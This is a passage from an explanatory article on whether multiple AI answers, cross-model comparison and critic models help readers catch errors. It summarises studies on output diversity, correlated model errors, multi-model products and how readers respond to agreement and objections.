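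Ten people used RELIC to check a biography of Don Featherstone, who created the pink plastic flamingo lawn ornament. The displayed answer gave his birthplace as Leominster, Massachusetts, as did most of the samples. In the session the researchers describe in detail, a participant noticed that one sample had Worcester instead, and that Worcester also appeared in the name of a school. The participant shortened the claim to "born in Massachusetts".

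That was a good decision, because Featherstone was born in Worcester. A large majority of the samples repeated the same error, and only one named the right city. RELIC helped because it showed the minority answer and the reader took it seriously.

People disagreed about how to treat a claim that most samples neither supported nor contradicted. Some deleted it, while others kept it if no sample contradicted it. Both policies can cause errors, because a model may leave out a true detail for lack of space or add a false one that no other sample mentions.

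The participants found RELIC easy to use (5.7 out of 7 on average) but were less confident in using it (4.6). The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether they caught more errors than they would have without the system. All ten participants said they would never deliberately ask ChatGPT the same question several times to compare the answers, which suggests that developers would have to build such comparisons in.

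Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) did include a comparison in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, a study of 15 blind or low-vision people who use AI to describe images. A sighted person can spot a wrong description by looking at the picture, but these users often have to ask somebody or try another app.

For each of nine difficult images, a participant got one description, a list of nine descriptions, or a combined version of the nine that noted where they agreed and disagreed. The nine descriptions came from three runs of each of three models, so the study mixes repeated sampling with comparison across models. Participants then had up to four minutes to point out anything that seemed unreliable.

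| Result | One description | List of nine | Combined version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged per image | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| False or speculative claims correctly flagged, in total | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| Sound claims flagged by mistake, in total | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Perceived reliability, from 1 to 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

These results are encouraging because the extra suspicion was mostly justified. Excluding matters of opinion, false alarms made up 22% of flags with one description, 20% with the list and 13% with the combined version. But nine descriptions contain more mistakes than one, so part of the increase in flags comes from having more errors to find. The researchers also chose images on which models were likely to differ. On an easy photograph, the nine descriptions would probably agree, and the display would add little.

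Omissions also misled one participant, who flagged a correct mention of Romania as unreliable because only some of the descriptions of a map included it. An interface could reduce such mistakes by distinguishing descriptions that contradict a claim from those that don't mention it.

### Why do a model's answers resemble one another?

Repeated sampling can only show alternatives that the model still produces. Developers first train a base model to predict text, then turn it into a useful assistant through several stages of post-training. Post-training usually makes answers better, but it also tends to make them more alike.

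In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed a small open model, Olmo 3, through each stage of post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs in which one answer is marked as better. In reinforcement learning, it earns a reward for answers that pass a check. The researchers drew 16 answers to each question on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows how much of the base model's variety remained after each stage, for a version that reasons before answering and one that answers directly.

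| Version | After fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons first | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Answers directly | 62% | 39% | 34% |

Versions that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93% of the variety on average. The researchers attribute much of the difference to the example answers used in training. The reasoning version learned to imitate only two other models, while the direct version's examples came from more sources. Switching off the reasoning did not restore the variety, which indicates that training had already narrowed the answers themselves.

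By another measure, the effective number of different answers among 16 was about 3.4 for the base model and about 1.8 for the finished models. On a set of school maths problems, the figure was 1.3, so a reader would learn hardly more from 16 answers than from one.

Some of this loss helps the user. On those maths problems, the reasoning version was right on 93% of first attempts and the base model on 56%, so much of the missing variety was wrong answers. But the researchers also found that correct answers became less varied, which accounted for 83% of the lost variety on a test of following instructions and 38% on a set of programming tasks.

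The wording often stayed as varied as before, or became more varied. In story writing, a score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while the score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Readers comparing samples can therefore mistake the same answer in different words for two independent opinions. Grouping answers by meaning guards against this mistake.

The reasoning version lost the most variety on TruthfulQA (79%), a test built around common misconceptions, and on PRISM (78%), which covers contested topics. The loss is harmless on a question about a misconception if the model's usual answer is correct, but if that answer is the misconception, further samples will mostly repeat it.

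### How a slight preference narrows the range

People's taste for familiar text may explain part of the narrowing. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that the raters who supply preference data systematically favour familiar text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites their finding that even between equally correct answers, raters tend to choose the one that a base model was more likely to write.

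Even a very slight preference for familiar answers can have a large effect, because the idealised formula for preference training given earlier raises the raters' odds to the tenth power when β = 0.1. Suppose the base model is twice as likely to write the more familiar of two answers, and raters choose that answer 51.7% of the time. Training then multiplies its odds by about (0.517/0.483)¹⁰ ≈ 2, so odds of 2 to 1 become 4 to 1.

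If raters' preference grows in proportion to the gap in familiarity, training squares every probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The chance that three samples are not all the same falls from 76% to 51%, and the chance that they include the rarest answer falls from 27% to 6%. Raters who barely notice the difference between two answers could therefore make one of them hard to find.

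Real training does not follow this calculation exactly, and whether it narrows a model's answers depends on the model and the data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that some models give answers that are too varied for the task, and that fine-tuning can correct either too much or too little variety.

### Ways to widen the range

The simplest remedy is to ask for several answers at once. Zhang, Yu and colleagues introduced verbalized sampling, in which the user asks for, say, five jokes about coffee and the probability of each. The user or the software then picks from the model's list. The method requires no further training. The researchers report that it made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as direct requests did, without making answers less accurate or less safe.

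The request for a list may matter more than the probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as a plain request for all the answers, or worse. With GPT-4o, the first 100 answers covered 92.8% of the target set after the plain request and 87.2% when the prompt also asked for probabilities. With a small Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%.

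For catching errors, a list also has a drawback that separate samples don't. A model that writes five answers in one reply can use the earlier ones when writing the later ones, so the formula for independent samples no longer applies. If the prompt requires five different answers to a question that has only one, the model may invent the other four. The disagreement then comes from the instruction and doesn't indicate how sure the model was.

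The stated probabilities can also mislead people. In the version of the prompt that *Gacha Decoding* (2026) prints, the number is an estimate of how likely the model is to give that response. A reader who sees "0.6" beside a medical claim could easily mistake it for the chance that the claim is true.

Developers can also change how a model is trained so that its answers vary more. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one method, DivPO, that keeps good but rare answers in the preference data. Another method, *Spectrum Tuning* (2025), trains a model on tasks with many valid outputs so that it learns to produce the whole range. If 60% of the people in a survey held one view and 40% held another, a model that matched the survey perfectly would give the first view on 60% of runs.

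Spectrum Tuning measured how closely models matched such targets. Ordinary training to follow instructions made the match worse than in the base model. Across 21 comparisons, the paper's method beat the base model in 10, equalled it in 10 and did worse in one. That is a good result for reproducing a range of views, but matching public opinion would be a bad goal for questions of fact. An assistant should not repeat a vaccine myth in 30% of its answers because 30% of the public believes it.

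Other methods change the model itself or how it reasons. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) restored some of a model's layers to their state before post-training, which made its answers more varied while keeping most of them correct. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that having a model think in different languages widened the range of cultural knowledge and values in its answers. This approach seems promising for contested questions, where a speaker of another language might well have raised an objection that English-speaking commenters would miss.

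### When is a different answer useful?

Showing several answers helps only if the reader can use the differences between them. On a factual question, two conflicting answers can't both be right, and the conflict is a sign that the model is unreliable on that point. The reader then needs a source that settles the matter, and more answers from the model would mostly add noise. On a question about how to live or what to value, people who agree on all the facts may still give different advice, so seeing several reasonable answers is helpful in itself, regardless of the model's confidence in each.

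The participants in these studies made a similar distinction. Those who asked Swoopes and colleagues' system about work-life balance welcomed disagreement more than those who gave it the logic puzzle. In Chen and colleagues' study, only one model mentioned that a dragonfly in a photograph was out of focus. A participant who regularly posts pictures online was pleased that it did, and thought that ChatGPT alone would not have pointed this out.

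Offering several answers to such questions also carries a risk. One person in the work-life balance group trusted a set of ten answers more because they could always find something in it that they approved of. Someone who wants to hear that they were right in a quarrel could likewise pick out the flattering answer and ignore the rest, even if the assistant is not sycophantic.

It makes sense, then, to present the two kinds of variety differently. When the samples disagree about a fact, the interface could mark the disputed point, show how many samples gave each version and link to a source. For a contested question, it could list the main positions and the reasons for each, without counts. Readers could mistake "eight out of ten answers" for a poll of people, when it only describes how often one model gives an answer, which depends heavily on its training.

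Software won't always be able to distinguish several points of view from mere incoherence. Karouzos and colleagues noticed that the reasoning version of Olmo 3 still contradicted itself on PRISM's contested topics, and they could not determine which of the two they were seeing. A practical test is whether looking something up would settle the disagreement. If it would, the reader is better off with the source than with both answers.

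The right answer to many everyday questions depends on circumstances as well as facts. If a model recommends overflow:hidden on seven runs out of ten and a scrollable alternative on the rest, three samples will include both methods 63% of the time. Both are valid CSS, so a programmer can't look up which is better in general, and may not realise from comparing the two that the choice depends on the page's visitors. The commenter in 2013 pointed out the limitation directly.

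## Do different models disagree enough to correct one another?

A model from another company might include a limitation that the first model leaves out. Some products now send the same question to two or three companies' models and show where the answers differ. This comparison can reveal a mistake only if the models don't all make it.

Crowds of people also struggle to correct errors that their members share. When many people guess how many sweets are in a jar, the average is usually close because high guesses cancel out low ones. But if the jar has a false bottom that nobody notices, the guesses will tend to be too high, and the average of a thousand will be hardly more accurate than the average of ten.

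### How many independent voices?

Survey statisticians have a formula for this. Suppose n voices are equally reliable, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they always coincide. If σ² is the variance of one voice's error, the variance of the average error is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. For m independent voices it would be σ²/m. The two are equal when

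m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

so m is the effective number of independent voices. Five models at ρ = 0.5 count as 5/3, or about 1.7. Adding models brings the number closer to 1/ρ, so at this correlation no panel can exceed two.

| Number of models | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.39 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 2.6 | 2 |

The middle column uses the correlation among nine models measured in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). The models came from seven companies and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or left it open. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people.

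The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

### How often do models choose the same wrong answer?

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For every pair of models, they counted how often the two picked the same wrong option when both were wrong.

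| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Random picking is a low baseline because good exam questions often include a tempting wrong option, which people choose too. The models' shared training therefore may not explain the whole gap. Whatever the cause, a reader who sees two models give the same wrong answer will probably take it as confirmation. But on HELM, two models that were both wrong gave different answers about 40% of the time, which would show the reader that at least one was wrong.

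Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, as did models with the same underlying design. More accurate models also had more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models using a measure called CAPA, which corrects for the fact that two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right:

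CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For example, two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree on about 65% of them if their errors were unrelated (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3). If they instead agree on 80%, their CAPA score is (0.80 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65), or about 0.42. The full measure also accounts for the probability each model gives to each option.

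Similarity also affects how models judge one another. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' free-text answers as right or wrong, without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's. Yet the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). A third model that compares two answers may therefore favour the one closer to what it would have written.

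### Does it help to choose models from different companies?

It helps a little, but the second model's accuracy may matter more. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models are wrong together. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂, the rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. The table shows results for yes-or-no questions when two models are each wrong 10% of the time. The correlations of 0.36 and 0.26 are averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured for pairs of open models, the first for pairs from the same family and the second for pairs from different families.

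| Correlation | Both wrong | First model's mistakes that the second contradicts | Chance that an agreed answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 90% | 1.2% |
| 0.26 | 3.3% | 67% | 3.9% |
| 0.36 | 4.2% | 58% | 4.8% |

In this example, even the more correlated model contradicts over half of the first model's mistakes, so a second opinion is worth having. But when the two models agree, the chance of error falls only from 10% to between 4% and 5%, compared with about 1% if they were independent. When they disagree, the first model is right half the time, so the reader still has to find out which answer is right.

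Cutting both models' error rates from 10% to 8% would reduce shared errors about as much as choosing a model from another family. In the researchers' tests, mixing families had a small and inconsistent benefit. They trained simple classifiers to use each model's internal activity, rather than its written answers, to judge whether it treated a claim as true. With one type of classifier, both models accepted 9.8% of false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in mixed pairs. With another type, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so which models were paired mattered far more than whether they came from the same family.

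Kohli also found that choosing models from different companies does little to guarantee independence. Among the nine models, the three most correlated pairs all came from different companies, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation (0.60).

### Is one good objection enough?

The effective number measures the value of an average or a vote, but peer correction doesn't need a majority. A single commenter objected to overflow:hidden, and readers could check the objection for themselves. The relevant measure is how often at least one model gets the answer right.

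The correlation between pairs of models can't settle whether they disagree enough to correct one another. Suppose three models are each wrong on half the questions, and the errors of any two are uncorrelated. If all three models' errors are fully independent, they are all wrong together on an eighth of the questions. But the errors of each pair would also be uncorrelated if either exactly one model or all three were wrong on every question, with the four possible patterns equally likely. All three would then be wrong on a quarter of the questions. The same is true of the pairs if either none or exactly two are wrong on every question, again with four equally likely patterns, and in that case at least one model is always right.

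In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) counted how often 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, all failed on the same problem. In a set of 330 maths problems, there were 17 (5.2%) that no model solved. The best model solved 83.6% of the set, so it missed about 11% that at least one other model solved.

The format of the questions made a large difference. On each of 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one model was right. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 such questions, there were 10 that no model answered correctly. With enough models and only a few options, one will sometimes pick the right answer by luck. People rarely give an assistant a list of options, so the result without them is probably closer to everyday use, although AI judges graded those answers and the numbers are small.

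Even when one model is right, the others can outvote it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that for 98.4% of exam-style questions, at least one of 15 models was right. The best model scored 90.5%, but a majority vote scored only 84.3%. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option.

Chen similarly found that combining three models by majority vote usually did worse than using the best of the three alone, because the weaker models outvoted it. Among models of similar accuracy, however, three different models beat three samples from the best one by 2.7 percentage points on average. Errors correlated at 0.80 between samples from the same model and 0.42 between different models. By the formula above, three samples are equivalent to about 1.2 independent answers, and three models to about 1.6. A second model is therefore a better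 check than a second sample if it is about as accurate as the first.

### Are people's errors more independent?

People share misconceptions too. Kohli estimated that ten people labelling the same sentences would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. Under the formula, these figures imply a correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16 between people and 0.33 to 0.39 between models.

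The comparison favours people because the majority of the same 100 people defined the right answer. Kohli also drew the ten human labels at random from that pool, so the simulated panellists could not influence one another. Forum users read earlier comments before they vote or reply, which makes their errors more correlated. Ambiguous sentences don't explain the whole gap, though, because the models were still worth only 2.7 votes where at least 80% of people agreed on the answer.

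Labelling sentences also can't measure the value of commenters' own experience with the code. Two models given the same question can draw only on their training and whatever they look up.

### Do models give the same advice?

Many requests for advice have no single correct answer, so researchers measure how similar models' answers are. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to a large group of models. Using software that scores how close two texts are in meaning, they found average similarities of 71% to 82% between different models' answers. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success, two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced exactly the same one.

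Those percentages are less alarming than they sound. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that answers to the same request typically score 0.70 to 0.72 for similarity even when they express different ideas. Much of the similarity could therefore come from answering the same question. Some convergence remained, because the original study's pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

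Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time. Of the 750 answers, 80.5% compared time to a river. People have used that metaphor since antiquity, and neither study has a usable set of human answers for comparison, so it isn't clear that a crowd would be more original. The concern for someone seeking advice is that a second model will often repeat the first one's most obvious suggestion. Rewording the request helped somewhat. For example, telling models to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose made the most common idea less dominant, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly.

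### What happens when models confer first?

Models could discuss a question before answering, as the agents in Grok's multi-agent version do. Discussion lets one model correct another, but it can also spread a mistake. Each model's answer depends partly on what the others wrote, so agreement after a discussion is weaker evidence that the answer is right than agreement between answers written separately.

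Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, tested this with groups of three agents running on the same model. The researchers didn't instruct any agent to deceive, but they gave one or more a false passage relevant to the question. They then compared each group's answer after a debate with the majority vote of three agents who answered separately, the same number of whom had read the passage.

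When one agent was misled, debating was never significantly better than voting separately. On moral questions, debating was 7 to 12 percentage points worse for all three models tested, because the misled agent sometimes persuaded the others instead of being outvoted. The other agents adopted its answer in 24% to 62% of cases when it spoke last, but in at most 17% when it spoke first.

Debate helped more when two or all three agents were misled, improving accuracy by up to 24 points over separate votes. A vote can't recover from a misled majority, but in a debate an agent with the right answer may persuade the others. The researchers chose passages that were known to mislead models, so the losses would probably be smaller with ordinary errors.

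A developer can get some of both benefits by having each model answer before it sees the others' answers, and keeping those first answers for the reader. But separate drafting doesn't help if the models rely on the same bad source. When all three agents had read the false passage, the debates ended 16 to 45 points below a single answer from a model that hadn't read it.

### Microsoft's Council and similar products

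Microsoft has built a version of this into Researcher, an agent in Microsoft 365 Copilot that searches the web and a user's work files to write reports. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a post on Microsoft's company blog, announced the feature, called Council, on 30 March. An Anthropic model and an OpenAI model work on the same request simultaneously, each writing a complete report. A third model, the judge, then summarises where the reports agree, where they differ and what appears in only one of them.

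Given the evidence above, Council has two good features. The models answer separately, so a wrong answer from one can't lead the other to drop a correct one. The user also gets both full reports and can check whether the judge's summary omits or misrepresents an objection. But reading two long reports takes time, and someone who reads only the summary relies on the judge, which may favour the report closer to the answer it would give. The announcement doesn't identify the judge model.

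In the announcement, gauravanand gives performance figures only for Critique, a companion feature in which a second model reviews the first one's draft. The announcement therefore includes no data on how often Council's two reports disagree, how accurately the judge describes the differences, or whether people make better decisions with Council than with a single report. According to Microsoft's support page, Council is available only through Frontier, the company's early-access programme.

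Perplexity, an AI search company, has a similar feature called Model Council. CIOL, a technology news site, says it runs three models at once, such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0. A fourth model then resolves conflicts where it can and writes a single answer that shows where the three agreed and differed. This is quicker to read than two reports, but it depends more on the fourth model's judgement. CIOL suggests that the display can alert users to blind spots. This works when one model's answer includes something another's omits, but a blind spot that all three share will appear as agreement.

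### How do readers use agreement and disagreement?

Experiments with other systems suggest that readers give weight to agreement, whether or not it is warranted. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, recruited 348 people for tasks such as predicting whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made a prediction, saw advice from one, three or five AI advisors, then made a final decision. Each advisor was right 70% of the time.

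Small panels made people more accurate than a single advisor did, but larger panels did not improve accuracy further. When the advisors mostly agreed, people followed them too readily. A single dissenting advisor reduced the pressure to conform, but wide disagreement confused people. The advisors were simple statistical models that the researchers had chosen to give varied predictions, with explanations written by GPT-4o. Three leading language models may disagree less often and so give people fewer useful dissenting opinions.

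*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seeing agreement makes people follow advice more often even when agreement doesn't make the advice more likely to be right. In the experiment, 240 people judged used-car prices with advice from a system that combined an assessment of the car's photographs with one of its specifications. The researchers selected cases so that the system was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed. Seeing that the assessments agreed still made people follow the advice more often, while seeing a disagreement did not change their decisions.

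The two assessments came from one system, so people may respond differently to reports from rival companies. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams answering questions with two AI agents. Teams were more accurate and changed their answers more readily when the agents agreed, and were more likely to reject good advice when the agents disagreed. People followed agreement in both this study and the car experiment, but it was a useful sign only in this study.

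Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, and explaining the conflict instead of each side's case. In a product like Council, the summary could lead with the disputed claims and the source behind each version. It could also warn readers not to treat the points of agreement as settled, because two models often make the same mistake.

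## Do readers gain from seeing a critic model's objections?

Two models that answer a question separately may both overlook a flaw that either could find if told to look for one. A critic model's only task is to look for flaws. In an example from *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), a user wanted Python code that opens files only if they are inside a folder called /safedir. ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path began with that name. OpenAI's critic, CriticGPT, objected that this was insecure because files in a folder such as /safedir2 would also pass the check, and it suggested a safer function.

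Shown beside the code, that comment helps a programmer in much the same way as the 2013 comment about overflow:hidden. But critic models also object to answers with nothing wrong in them, and a reader who can't tell good objections from bad ones may be worse off for seeing them.

### How to train a critic

OpenAI's first critic model learned to imitate criticisms written by people. For *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) had people read summaries of stories and articles and write down the faults, such as a missing detail or a false statement. The model also learned to score criticisms by whether they were valid and helpful, so the software could list the most promising ones first.

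To test the critic, the researchers asked people to write summaries with a subtle, deliberate flaw and to record what it was. Reviewers who saw up to eight of the critic's comments found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for reviewers working alone. The writers judged about the same share of criticisms valid in both groups (71% with help and 73% without), so the critic had not simply made reviewers less selective.

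CriticGPT, two years later, learned from ratings instead of examples. Most of its training followed these steps:

1. A contractor takes code that ChatGPT has written, inserts a subtle bug and describes it. The contractor also checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
2. The model writes several critiques of the altered code.
3. The contractor rates each critique from 1 to 7 on several points: whether it caught the planted bug, whether it missed anything serious, whether it invented problems or quibbled, and how helpful it was overall.
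4. A reward model learns to predict the overall ratings, and further training adjusts the critic to write critiques that score highly.

The planted bug gives raters something definite to look for. Without it, they have to judge whether an obscure complaint about unfamiliar code is correct, and they agree with one another less often. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in OpenAI's automated tests. But bugs planted by people differ from the mistakes models make on their own.

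CriticGPT still did well on natural mistakes, where contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code.

### More catches, more inventions

A critic that makes more complaints is more likely to include the one that matters, but also more likely to include false ones. McAleese and colleagues built a control for this. Their software generates 28 critiques and picks the one with the highest value of

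reward model's score + λ × number of passages criticised.

A higher λ favours longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also report more problems that don't exist. The researchers said they did not know which setting would help human reviewers most.

People can filter out some of the problems a critic model invents. When contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete or rewrite them, their critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented problems, though still more than critiques by people working alone.

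The researchers also ran the critic on answers, mostly not about code, that one person had already rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When contractors re-rated flawless answers without a critique, they marked only 6% as similarly poor. The critic had therefore found real errors that people had missed, but about three quarters of its objections did not identify anything that serious.

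The rate of false alarms varies widely between models. *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026) reports how often five models found fault with correct database queries. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 47% of cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 33% and o1-preview in 7%, while the other two never did. Each model was tested on only 15 cases, so one with no false alarms could have a true false-alarm rate of up to about 20%. All five models are also old by now.

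A more recent paper, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), tested when a critic helps AI judges assess answers to code and logic problems. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. In two of five model pairings, these conditions did not hold and the critic made no difference. The judges in those pairings also did much less checking of their own after the critic had commented.

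### Why objections get less reliable as assistants improve

Suppose a critic objects to 70% of wrong answers and 15% of right ones. If q is the share of answers that are wrong, the share of objections that are sound is

0.70q / (0.70q + 0.15(1 − q)).

The table applies this to 1,000 answers from a mediocre assistant and 1,000 from a good one.

| Per 1,000 answers | 20% are wrong | 2% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
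| Wrong answers with an objection | 140 | 14 |
| Right answers with an objection | 120 | 147 |
| Share of objections that are sound | 54% | 9% |
| Wrong answers without an objection | 60 | 6 |

The critic is equally good in both columns, but the better assistant gives it fewer errors to find and more correct answers to object to wrongly. Even if it caught every error, only 12% of its objections to the better assistant would be sound. To get back to 54%, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 15% to about 1.2%. So for its objections to stay as reliable, a critic's false-alarm rate has to fall roughly as fast as the assistant's error rate.

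False alarms take up readers' time. With the mediocre assistant, a reader who checks every objection looks into about two for each error found. With the good assistant, the number is between eleven and twelve. If each check takes two minutes, finding an error takes about 4 minutes with the mediocre assistant and 23 with the good one. Spending 23 minutes is worthwhile if the error is in the dose of a medicine, but not if it is in a quiz answer.

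The calculation may be too pessimistic about the future, because progress that improves assistants should also improve critics. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticise, but their ability to criticise improved faster. But the few errors that remain as assistants improve may well be subtle, in which case the critic will catch fewer than 70% of them.

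Error rates also differ between subjects. An assistant that is wrong 2% of the time overall may be wrong 20% of the time about local planning rules, and more than half of the critic's objections on that subject would be worth reading.

An objection can also be useful when the answer is correct. A critic model's comment about the limitation of `overflow:hidden` under a technically correct answer counts as a false alarm by the table's standard, but it may be what the reader needed to know.

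### What do readers do with a second opinion?

Readers may respond to objections by trusting the answer less, whether or not the answer is right, without checking the objections. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) observed this in *Does More Advice Help?*, where people judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. Everyone saw an AI model's verdict, which was right on 15 of the 20. Some also saw another person's verdict.

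In the first experiment, with 428 people, those who always saw a second opinion accepted fewer of the AI's wrong verdicts but rejected more of its right ones, and their accuracy did not change significantly. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that a typical participant without a second opinion followed the AI about 87% of the time when it was right and 79% when it was wrong. When a peer who usually agreed with the AI disagreed with it, these figures fell to about 67% and 55%, so the disagreement made people doubt the AI almost as much when it was right as when it was wrong.

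In a second experiment, with 516 people, some participants were told that the second opinion came from another AI model. The label made no significant difference. Labeling also did not significantly change the effect of approval in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. Accuracy fell in two of the four groups that saw second opinions.

These second opinions were poor substitutes for a critic's objections because each was a single word, with no reasons for a reader to check. Many were also wrong. The least agreeable peers matched the AI on about 30% of reviews. The AI was right on 75%, so these peers were right on at most about 55%.

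In a third experiment, 336 people saw the second opinion only if they clicked a button. The overall pattern was similar to before. But among those who asked for second opinions, overreliance fell without a rise in underreliance when the second opinions usually agreed with the AI. This last result is weaker evidence than the rest because people chose whether to click, but it suggests that readers have some sense of when an answer needs a second look.

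Readers can know that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment in which people saw a model's two best candidate answers to questions it had low confidence on. They adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Those who rejected a wrong suggestion answered correctly only 28.9% of the time. An objection that includes an alternative, as CriticGPT's did, is more useful than one that only casts doubt.

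Warnings vaguer than a critic's objections do little. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 people chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine, some with a confidence rating or information about sources. These additions slightly changed how people saw the chatbot, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. In interviews, some people took a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right or that came from the cited source. An objection to a particular line of code avoids that confusion.

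### Can readers learn whom to believe?

A forum reader learns over time that certain commenters are usually right. In principle, someone who uses an assistant and a critic every day could learn the same about them. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people learn this about an assistant. Participants discussed five reasoning questions with a chatbot, which the researchers had instructed to always argue for the right answer with some people and always for the wrong one with others.

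When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust the helpful chatbot 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, they had no idea which kind they were dealing with, and the consistently wrong chatbot persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the consistently right one. A critic's objection could serve as a warning from outside the conversation, but only if readers have some reason to believe the critic over the assistant. They can't learn how often its objections are false alarms unless they eventually get feedback on whether those objections were correct.

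Looking things up may not solve this. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people who researched GPT-4's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. The 106 freelancers in the study each got 48 difficult questions about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and then did about 20 minutes of online research. They knew that the answers were right most of the time but not always.

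The researchers suspect confirmation bias. Someone who has just read a plausible argument for an answer tends to notice whatever supports it. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and each one the reader verifies makes the conclusion seem more likely to be right.

Half of the participants also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to test its answer. The list did not help, as average accuracy was 73% with it and 74% without. Ten people who worked without AI also scored 73%. Experts thought that only about 40% of the questions would have helped a beginner, so this was a weak critic. The questions also suggested where to look but did not point out any errors.

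### Arguments for both answers

Another way to counter confirmation bias is to give readers a case against an answer before they settle on it. Recchia and colleagues tried this in their first study, with 192 people. Each person answered four two-option questions with help from a chatbot, whose own answers were right on three of them. Before the conversation, half of the participants read model-written arguments for both options.

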